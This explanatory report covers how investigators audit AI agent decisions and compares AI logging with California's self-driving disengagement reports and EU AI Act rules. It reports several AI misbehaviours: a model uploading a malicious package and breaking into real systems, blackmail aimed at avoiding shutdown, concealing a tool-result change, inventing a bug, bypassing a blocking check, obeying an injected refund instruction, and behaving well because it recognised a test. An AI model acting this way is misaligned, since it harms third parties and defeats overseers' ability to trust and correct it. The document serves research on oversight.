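Removing the urgent line lowers the share by 58 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the line was a cause. The thank-you version shows that the agent wasn't just reacting to a shorter invoice. The supplier's name makes a difference of 2 points, well within the margin of error. The total caused the hold but had no visible effect on the proposal.

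Without the line, the agent still proposes the payment in 34 runs. At least 58 of the 92 proposals made with the line (63%) therefore depended on it, but nobody can tell whether the logged proposal was one of them.

*DailySafe* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 60 conversations about everyday risks. The researchers changed one earlier message from the user and kept the final request the same. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Each model answered both versions three times:

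| Model | Went along with the plan, risk present | Went along, risk removed | Interventions that disappeared with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

The risk was a cause of most interventions. But in 17% to 30% of them, the model still didn't go along once the vehicle fitted, so an entry that gave the height as the reason would be doubtful there. (Claude Opus 5.5 classified all the replies, including its own.)

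The reason given in a log entry can suggest which input to test. *Model Incrimination* uses a model's written reasoning this way, as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the environment. In July 2026, Anthropic relied on a model's reasoning without such a test. Several of its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic took this as the explanation, and later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about the model's beliefs.

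For the later assessment, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. That share should have fallen if the model had been acting on its stated belief. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

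The position of a change can matter as much as its content. Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. An investigator who tried only one position would misjudge how much such a rule influences the model.

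A changed input can also be unrealistic. If an investigator deletes the invoice total, the agent may refuse to pay because the invoice looks broken, and that refusal would not show how the agent uses totals. Language models may also detect that a situation is staged. Gerson and Aditya, who built environments for studying models' motives, found many ways such environments can be contrived.

The number of runs depends on how many possible causes the investigator considers. Testing ten inputs one at a time, with 100 runs for each and 100 for the original, takes 1,100 runs. But if two inputs are each enough to produce the decision, this method can miss both, because changing one leaves the other in place. Testing every combination of the ten inputs can reveal such cases, but it takes 102,400 runs, 100 for each of 1,024 versions.

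### Resampling from a chosen point

An investigator who doesn't know which input to change can keep the record up to a certain step, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often the outcome changes.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies this to a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Here are invented results for that case:

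| Step from which the model starts again | Runs that still end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 45% |
| Deciding to refund | 47% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because re-running from the lookup also repeats the decision. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step with a clear effect, which here is the decision. An interrupt log that recorded only the refund would miss the decision, which came one step earlier. Language models do poorly when asked to identify the responsible step from a transcript, with a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark.

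Failures that need two mistakes are harder to attribute to individual steps. Suppose a wrong payment occurs only if the agent misreads the invoice and also skips a check on the supplier, and each mistake occurs in 30% of re-runs. Repeating either step alone prevents the wrong payment 70% of the time. Repeating both prevents it 91% of the time, because both mistakes recur in 9% of runs. The separate effects add up to 140 points, more than the 91 points for repeating both. Shah therefore uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages a step's effect when the other mistake stays in place (70 points) and its effect when the other step is repeated too (30 − 9 = 21 points). Each step gets 45.5 points, and the two add up to 91. In an artificial test with a known total of 91, Shah's program gave the two steps 44 and 45 points and a third, irrelevant step about zero. Shah validated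 the method on artificial cases like this one and used simulated tools, since real ones could issue the refund again.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled models' written reasoning from individual sentences. In their fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. For each of four models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer reappeared. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the rate of blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

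If a log had stored the sentence about survival as the reason, readers would have had a dramatic explanation with little evidence behind it. A test with a changed input also suggests this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues deleted an instruction to analyse the situation and its implications for the model's goals, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

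Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of editing the reasoning. Sentences they wrote or took from other runs had little effect on the outcome, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An investigator who inserts a handwritten doubt and sees no change may therefore wrongly conclude that doubts don't affect the decision.

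Sometimes no single step explains a decision. In a variant of the hint experiment, the researchers took part of the reasoning a model had written with the hint, put it into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider a step.

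Re-running a model from a logged point shows what it tends to do from there, but the logged decision may have been unusual. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model broke into third-party systems, recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. A log would record this as the model respecting a limit. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. If each further set of ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its choices were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

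Inserted text can also distort these figures. The model backed off every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the systems were real, and it never backed off when the opening statement was that they were simulated. But a neutral opening also raised the rate of backing off, from 5.5% to 14%. Some of that increase may be chance, or it may be an effect of inserting any text at all.

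Resampling a decision takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations per sentence, 50 sentences of reasoning require 5,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues call this the method's main limitation and consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

### Reading the model's activations

The probes that predicted whether a model would use a hint read its activations, the numbers it computes for every token at each layer. Storing them all would take a lot of space, about 1.3 megabytes per token for a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer. It takes less space to keep the text and the model, and recompute the activations by running the text through the model again. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model normally lacks.

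Anthropic researchers described a new way of reading activations in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. To build it, they measured how a small change in the activation *h* at one layer changes the activation at the last layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The average is a matrix *J* for each layer. The model already has a matrix *W* that turns last-layer activations into scores for words, so the lens computes:

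scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranking words serve as a rough description of the activation.

The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar blackmail scenario. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown, along with "fake" and "fictional". To test whether recognizing an artificial situation affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the activation patterns for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran it again. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. Recognizing the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still declined in most runs. This experiment is stronger evidence than the word list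 alone because the researchers changed the patterns and measured the result.

The lens can also point to conflicts that leave no log entry. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received a wrong result from a tool and replaced it with the correct value without telling the user. The lens showed "secret" just after the wrong result. In another test, the model failed to find a bug in code and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, before it had written anything that suggested deception.

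But "panic" labels a pattern and doesn't establish that the model panicked. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. According to the paper, a well-practised behaviour might also bypass the patterns that the lens picks up. So the absence of "fake" from the list would not show that a purchasing agent was honest about an invoice.

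Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 shows how hard such readings are to interpret. It used a tool that describes activations in paragraphs, which can contain invented details. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated (19%), the tool's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. Some descriptions of the model's answers to later questions read "building a justification for continuing". That might reveal a rationalization or only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic called the evidence weak and said it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience with them.

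### Choosing which decisions to re-run

Nobody seems to have published a study that used an interrupt log to choose which decisions to examine with these methods. Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts. Its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

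*If we had a misalignment warning shot* comes closest to the idea of re-running a logged decision. It proposes that companies pass the most suspicious incidents flagged by their monitoring to investigators, who would re-run them. The monitoring would have to raise few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work. Companies would also have to keep at least the message history and a copy of the files.

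One of its examples starts from a blocked action. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software and save its changes, but errors already in the code made the check block the save. In 13% of runs, the model found a way around the block without fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests it was avoiding the work. The researchers built this situation themselves, so the example shows that a block can be a good place to start, but not how well someone could find such cases in a company's own log.

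A company that re-ran only held payments would learn nothing about how the agent handles invoices under 10,000 euros, so it should also re-run a random sample of payments that were not held.

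## Counting interruptions in California's self-driving tests

Most companies keep their interrupt logs private, but California made a large one public. In 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on California roads to report every disengagement, roughly a moment when the software stopped driving or a person took over for safety. The DMV published the reports each year. Researchers used them to study why disengagements happened, and journalists used them to judge the technology. The DMV ended the requirement in April 2026.

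### What a report contained

Companies had to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing. They did not have to report a driver taking over to park at the end of a shift. Seven manufacturers filed the first reports on 1 January 2016, according to *Analysis of autopilot disengagements occurring during autonomous vehicle testing*.

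Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, list the fields of the later form:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Company, permit, date, vehicle identification number | Filled in by the company |
| Can the car operate without a driver? Was a driver present? | Yes or no |
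| Who initiated the disengagement | Software, test driver, remote operator or passenger |
| Place | Freeway, interstate, expressway, highway, street or parking facility |
| Facts causing the disengagement | Free text |

The form had no list of reasons like the one in UN Regulation 157. It also had a field for the date but not the time, so five disengagements on one day could have been minutes or hours apart.

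Some early reports, which had no fixed format, gave more detail. One Nissan entry gives the date and time (4 January 2016, 1:25 PM), the weather (sunny and dry) and an explanation: "Software module froze. As a result driver safely disengaged and resumed manual control." A Waymo entry gives only the month, the type of road and the reason, "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user".

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reproduces both entries and describes a crash for which Waymo gave the same reason. Waymo's car had signalled a right turn and stopped, then edged forward to see the cross traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn, moved off and hit it. An analyst who had only the stated reason would have blamed that driver, but Banerjee and colleagues thought the Waymo car bore a significant share of the responsibility,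 because other drivers couldn't anticipate what it would do.

The last edition came out in February 2026. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counted more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Cars drove nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, without a driver inside, according to the State Assembly's paper. Khan and colleagues counted 8,216 disengagements in the 2022 reports and 6,562 in the 2023 reports.

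The reports covered only testing. A company with a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service, didn't have to report disengagements in that service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, so the reports probably don't cover most of its driving.

### What researchers found

Banerjee and colleagues studied 5,328 disengagements by 144 cars from September 2014 to November 2016. They converted scanned reports into text and built a dictionary of phrases that indicated particular faults. A program then gave each entry the label that shared the most keywords with it. For example, "didn't see the lead vehicle" counted as a failure to recognize the surroundings. They attributed 64% of disengagements to the machine-learning system (about 44% to perception and 20% to planning and control).

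That 64% seems to come from only four companies. The paper's breakdown of causes omits Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, and it excludes Tesla because the program couldn't classify 98% of Tesla's entries. Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo filed 1,431 of the 5,328 entries, and their figures combine to 64%. The label "machine learning" was also broad enough to cover sudden changes outside the car, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles, and even the reckless road user in Waymo's entry.

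*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) draws on a much larger log of 159,840 disengagements over 3,669,472 miles. Khan and colleagues explain that about 147,000 of these came from two companies that described every human takeover as "operator takeover", which only restates the event, like "physician approved override" in the Saudi hospital records. Boggs and colleagues removed these and other unsuitable entries, such as planned tests. People had initiated 75% of the remaining 5,731 disengagements.

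They then used a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of one outcome against another:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability that the software, rather than a person, initiated the disengagement. The *x*'s are factors such as the type of road, the stated cause and the months of testing so far, and the *b*'s measure their influence. The software was more likely to have initiated the disengagement when the cause was a planning, hardware or software problem, and slightly more likely as testing went on. According to the abstract, it was less likely to have done so on streets than on freeways, but the paper's highlights give the opposite result, so one of the two must be a mistake. The model compares disengagements with one another and doesn't estimate how often they happen per mile.

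Khan and colleagues found that drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, often out of caution. Only 4% of the descriptions were distinct, because companies reused the same sentences. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023.

The three studies give quite different pictures of the causes:

| Study | Years of testing | Perception | Planning and related faults | Hardware and software |
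|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2014–2016 | 44% | 20%, including control | 34% |
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 21% | 35% | 26% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 17% | 45%, including prediction of other road users | 17% |

The table can't show that the cars learned to see better. The DMV never defined categories of causes, so researchers made up their own, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) points out. For instance, Banerjee and colleagues counted bad weather as a perception problem, while Boggs and colleagues put it in a separate category.

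Khan and colleagues noticed that some of the prompts companies gave drivers for describing a disengagement also changed between 2022 and 2023. In one year, the share of Apple's reports categorized under planning fell from 32% to 8%, and the share under prediction rose from 25% to 60%. Apple may have fixed its planning software, or it may have started describing the same problems differently.

Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a program to group the 2023 descriptions by similarity, then named the groups by hand. This makes sorting faster but can't restore details the companies left out. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) took a more promising approach. It found the text of the 2021 reports often ambiguous, so it also used public videos of test drives to compare the road with what the car's display showed.

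### Why miles per disengagement is a poor measure

People usually compared companies by dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated that GM Cruise had driven 1,254 miles per disengagement in 2017, and treated such figures as failure rates. Harris wrote in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that a self-driving car in California had "failed about every 3 hours" over a year. The DMV warned that the reports weren't designed for comparing companies.

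One problem is that companies test on different roads. Take two invented operators, Alder and Birch, that each drive 100,000 miles:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| City miles per disengagement | 500 | 400 |
| Freeway miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| City miles driven | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway miles driven | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Total disengagements | 164 | 70 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 610 | 1,429 |

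Alder does better on both types of road but looks less than half as good overall, because it tests mostly in the city.

Caution distorts the figure as well. Suppose instead that Alder and Birch drive 100,000 miles each on the same roads, and that Alder tells its drivers to take over whenever they have a doubt:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 10 | 16 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 190 | 4 |
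| Crashes without a takeover | 0 | 4 |
| Reported disengagements | 200 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 5,000 |

Birch's software made twice as many dangerous mistakes and its cars crashed four times, but its interruption figure is ten times better. The crashes aren't counted as interruptions because nobody took over from the software.

A public ranking by miles per disengagement rewards companies for making their tests more dangerous. Alder could raise its figure without changing its software by telling its drivers to wait until a crash looked likely before taking over. Precautionary takeovers might then fall from 190 to 30, and Alder would report 2,500 miles per disengagement, but some drivers would react too late.

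The result also depends on what a company counts as a disengagement. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened and disregarded cases where nothing bad would have followed. If Alder and Birch both did this, and their simulations were accurate, Alder would report 10 disengagements and Birch 16. Alder would then lead, with 10,000 miles per disengagement to Birch's 6,250.

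Bosch reported 2,067 disengagements in 1,918 miles of testing up to 2016, more than one a mile, and described all of them as planned tests. GM Cruise described its early disengagements the same way. Its second report showed about 65 miles per disengagement, and a year later the figure was 1,254, a nineteenfold increase. Its software probably improved, but we can't tell from the count how much of the increase came from that rather than from changes in routes or reporting.

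A single disengagement can also matter more than thousands of others, but a total counts them all equally, even when a nervous driver only touched the brake. In October 2021 a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. A diagnostic program had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position.

### The case for the reports

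Boggs (2019), in *Harnessing Crash and Disengagement Data*, called California "the only transparent state" because it made companies publish their crashes, disengagements and test miles. She counted a disengagement as a near miss because the driver makes a crash less likely by taking over. This seems to give the log too much credit, since many takeovers were precautionary, but her point about transparency holds. Banerjee and colleagues knew of no other public dataset on failures of self-driving cars. The reports also came out every year, so an outsider could at least ask why a company's figures had changed.

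The DMV could have fixed many of the faults. Khan and colleagues sorted the causes into 38 types and suggested that companies use the list as a template. The figures would have been much easier to compare if the form had included such a list, a common definition of a precautionary takeover, and the miles driven on each type of road. Companies would still have had a reason to undercount, and outsiders would have had no easy way to check their counts.

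### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV chose to replace the disengagement reports. After it published draft rules in April 2025, commenters asked it to collect reports of system failures instead, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting. In the same document, the DMV concludes that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions.

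That is a fair criticism of the log, though the legal definition had never asked for routine interventions. The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and require three kinds of event report:

| Report | Trigger | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
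| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Testing with or without a driver |

Companies must also report crashes and miles driven, and hand over police notices of traffic violations. They submit the data in a standard file format, with a dictionary that defines every field and unit. This should remove much of the variation that troubled researchers. Some of the reports now cover commercial services as well.

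Hard braking is the easiest of the three to measure consistently, since a sensor can detect it and a company can't avoid an entry by rewording the reason. Sudden braking can also cause rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited in the State Assembly's paper. But because of the threshold, a company doesn't have to report a car that brakes violently for a pedestrian on a 25 mph street.

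The report must name the type of object that seemed to trigger the braking. The DMV had also wanted companies to fully describe the causes and what they did about them, but dropped this because companies would have had to collect the information by hand. An entry may therefore list "pedestrian" as the apparent trigger without showing whether a pedestrian was there.

System failures are harder to define. The study of the 2021 reports attributed 69% of disengagements to software that handled the road badly, for example by missing an object, and only 14% to faults such as a crashed program. If a company decides that only faults are malfunctions, most events in the old log will be missing from the new one. The mention of degraded performance may prevent such a narrow reading, but the company still makes the first judgement.

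Before immobilization reports were required, the DMV learned of stranded cars from social media and the news. The reports must include how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These details now matter for penalties too. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a rule that applies to cars that block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

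Still, a long stop may not count as an immobilization. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. According to the State Assembly's paper, the cars eventually completed their trips. If a stopped car sets off again by itself, or after advice from a remote employee who doesn't drive it, the company doesn't seem to have to report the stop under the definition.

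### Objections and public access

Companies complained about the work the new reports require. The reports overlap with crash reports that companies already send to the federal government, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The Teamsters union sued the DMV in August 2026 over driverless trucks, not the reports, CBS News reported in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

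The State Assembly's paper raises a different concern about the police notices. An officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it's unclear how they could check that the notice arrived. The company therefore controls whether the DMV receives a notice of the company's own violation.

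The public can see less of the testing than before. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, and later disengagements will probably never be made public. Companies send the new reports to the DMV through its web portal, and it's unclear whether outsiders will be able to read individual entries. Crash reports remain a separate source. Companies filed 927 with the federal government in the 12 months before the June hearing, but these reports don't include takeovers that prevented a crash.

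*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A driverless car can pass smoothly through a closed lane without triggering any of the new event reports, unless it crashes or a police officer sees it. It has no test driver to take over, and it doesn't brake hard or get stuck.

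## What the law requires to be logged, and who may see it

California's new rules name the events that a self-driving car company must report, and UN Regulation 157 lists the ones a car must record. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, covers many more kinds of software. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to build in logging, but largely lets them decide what to log.

Two annexes determine what counts as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and migration control. Annex I lists product safety laws, for example on lifts and medical devices, and mainly covers AI that serves as a safety component. An agent that pays suppliers probably fits neither, so the company in the purchasing example could keep no log without breaking this law. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants has duties under the Act, which calls the employer the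 deployer and the company that develops the software the provider.

### What Article 12 leaves open

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that help with three tasks:

- identifying situations that may lead to a risk or to a substantial modification of the system
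- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Only remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in camera footage, gets a list of fields:

| Part of an entry | Most high-risk systems | Remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Events relevant to the three tasks, with no list | Each use, the database searched, the input behind each match, and who verified the results |
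| Reason | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Time | Not mentioned | Start and end of each use |

A regulator would probably reject a log without times, since it would be of little use for any of the three tasks, but might accept one without reasons. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

Even the biometric list has gaps. If the software checks 1,000 faces and matches 12, the log needs to hold the input for only those 12, so nobody could re-run the other 988 to see whether the software missed someone. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log must identify both people but need not record whether they disagreed.

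Article 12 doesn't mention human overrides either, but a deployer may need a record of them to show that it has put competent people in charge of oversight, as the Act requires. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organizational chart doesn't prove this and lists better evidence: the named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An interrupt log could supply much of this evidence.

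One argument for keeping the law vague is that a list of events that suits a ranking program wouldn't suit one that reads X-rays. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Two that deal with logging were still drafts in 2025. They are ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies, and prEN 18229-1, a European text that also covers transparency and human oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. A provider without an official standard to follow has to describe its own solution in the system's technical documentation.

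### How long to keep logs, and from when

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the period must suit the system's purpose and that other laws, particularly data protection law, can change it. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to store data.

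Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute about a job. Suppose an employer deletes its logs after six months and rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028. If she learns in August that the software rejected many people like her, the employer will already have deleted the entry about her.

The words "under its control" leave another gap. Many ranking programs send CVs to a language model that a third company runs. That company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the ranking program, so neither article obviously covers its records.

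None of these duties apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for Annex I systems, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The wording of Article 12 stayed the same, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. For AI in machinery, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

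The duties may never apply to older systems. If an employer starts using a ranking program in November 2027, for example, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### What a compliance check asks

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment software. Of these, 63 concern Article 12. Here are some of them, in shortened form:

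| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Type | Do you log every borderline decision, such as an applicant just below the cut-off, or only spikes in the error rate? |
| Trigger | Which confidence score or false-positive rate triggers an entry? |
| Reason | Does an entry about a risk include the input, the model version and the processing steps, so that someone can look for the cause? |
| Time | How much time passed between the first warning and the suspension of the system? |
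| Outside models | Does the log show each request to an external model, the answer and the version? |
| Tampering | Can you detect an unauthorized change or deletion? |
| Access | Who can read, search or export the log? |

Under Article 26, a deployer who has reason to think that the system poses a risk must suspend it "without undue delay". Two timestamps could show whether the deployer did so.

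These questions go well beyond the wording of Article 12, which doesn't mention causes or model versions. But they include no minimum standard for an acceptable answer. Suppose two ranking programs each shortlist applicants who score at least 65. One logs everyone who falls short by three points or less, and the other logs only monthly spikes in rejections. An applicant with 64 points appears only in the first log, yet both providers can answer the question about borderline decisions. Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation of the questions to future work.

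Answering some questions would also require a more intrusive log. For example, to show that a candidate's origin was outside the population approved for the system, the provider would have to record applicants' origins.

### Whether a log counts as an explanation

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge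 the decision.

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people, under Article 15(1)(h), to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. It could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

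Suppose a ranking program's log records that at 09:12:44 a rule removed applicant 318 from the shortlist because her score of 61 was below the minimum of 65. The entry would probably satisfy neither right. It shows part of the software's role, but not why she got 61 or whether a recruiter ever looked at the rejected applications. Adding the program's full trace would make matters worse under the Court's reading, because she would have every step but no intelligible account of them.

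The employer could instead tell her that the software found two years of experience where the job asked for five, that with five years she would have scored 70, and that recruiters saw only applicants above the minimum. The statement about her score with five years answers the second question on Doshi-Velez and colleagues' list, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. To find this out, the employer has to run the program again with an altered CV, so it needs the original CV, the job description and the same model version. Article 12 doesn't clearly require any of these, but without them the employer may be unable to give a true explanation. Using the language model's own written reason for the score instead would be risky, since it may not describe what was actually applied.

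The two rights overlap, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 can still be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. One difference is that the GDPR provision is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers cases where a recruiter reads the software's score and then decides.

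artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the right to an explanation takes effect, and the Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter that contains it. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system qualifies before December 2027. It also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, so for 16 months an applicant may have a right to an explanation without the AI Act requiring anyone to tell her that such a system was used.

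### Who has access

Once the postponed duties apply, access to the information will be uneven:

| Who | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Its own records of the model |
| Provider of the ranking program | The logs it controls, and general documentation about the model |
| Employer | The logs it controls, and instructions for use |
| National supervisory authority | The provider's logs on a reasoned request, and the employer's cooperation |
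| Equality body | Information it needs for its work, through the supervisory authority |
| Applicant | Notice that the employer uses the system, and an explanation on request |

The applicant depends on everyone above her in the table. Punzi and colleagues point out that a model's developer only has to share a limited part of the documentation it keeps for the authorities with companies that build on the model. Under the Act, the two companies must settle further details in a written agreement, but the developer usually has more bargaining power. If the provider can't find out that the model has changed, the employer can't either, and the employer's explanation to the applicant may describe the wrong version.

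Technical records also tend to suit the people who build a system. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, of which 46 were research papers, and recorded which functions each one clearly described:

| Function | Documents |
|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
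| An independent check of the work | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

They concluded that traces are primarily for debugging and only secondarily for accountability to the people affected. For example, a trace may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorized the recipient or who can retract the message. If an agent changes a colleague's records, the colleague may not know that an agent was involved and has no reference number to quote in a complaint.

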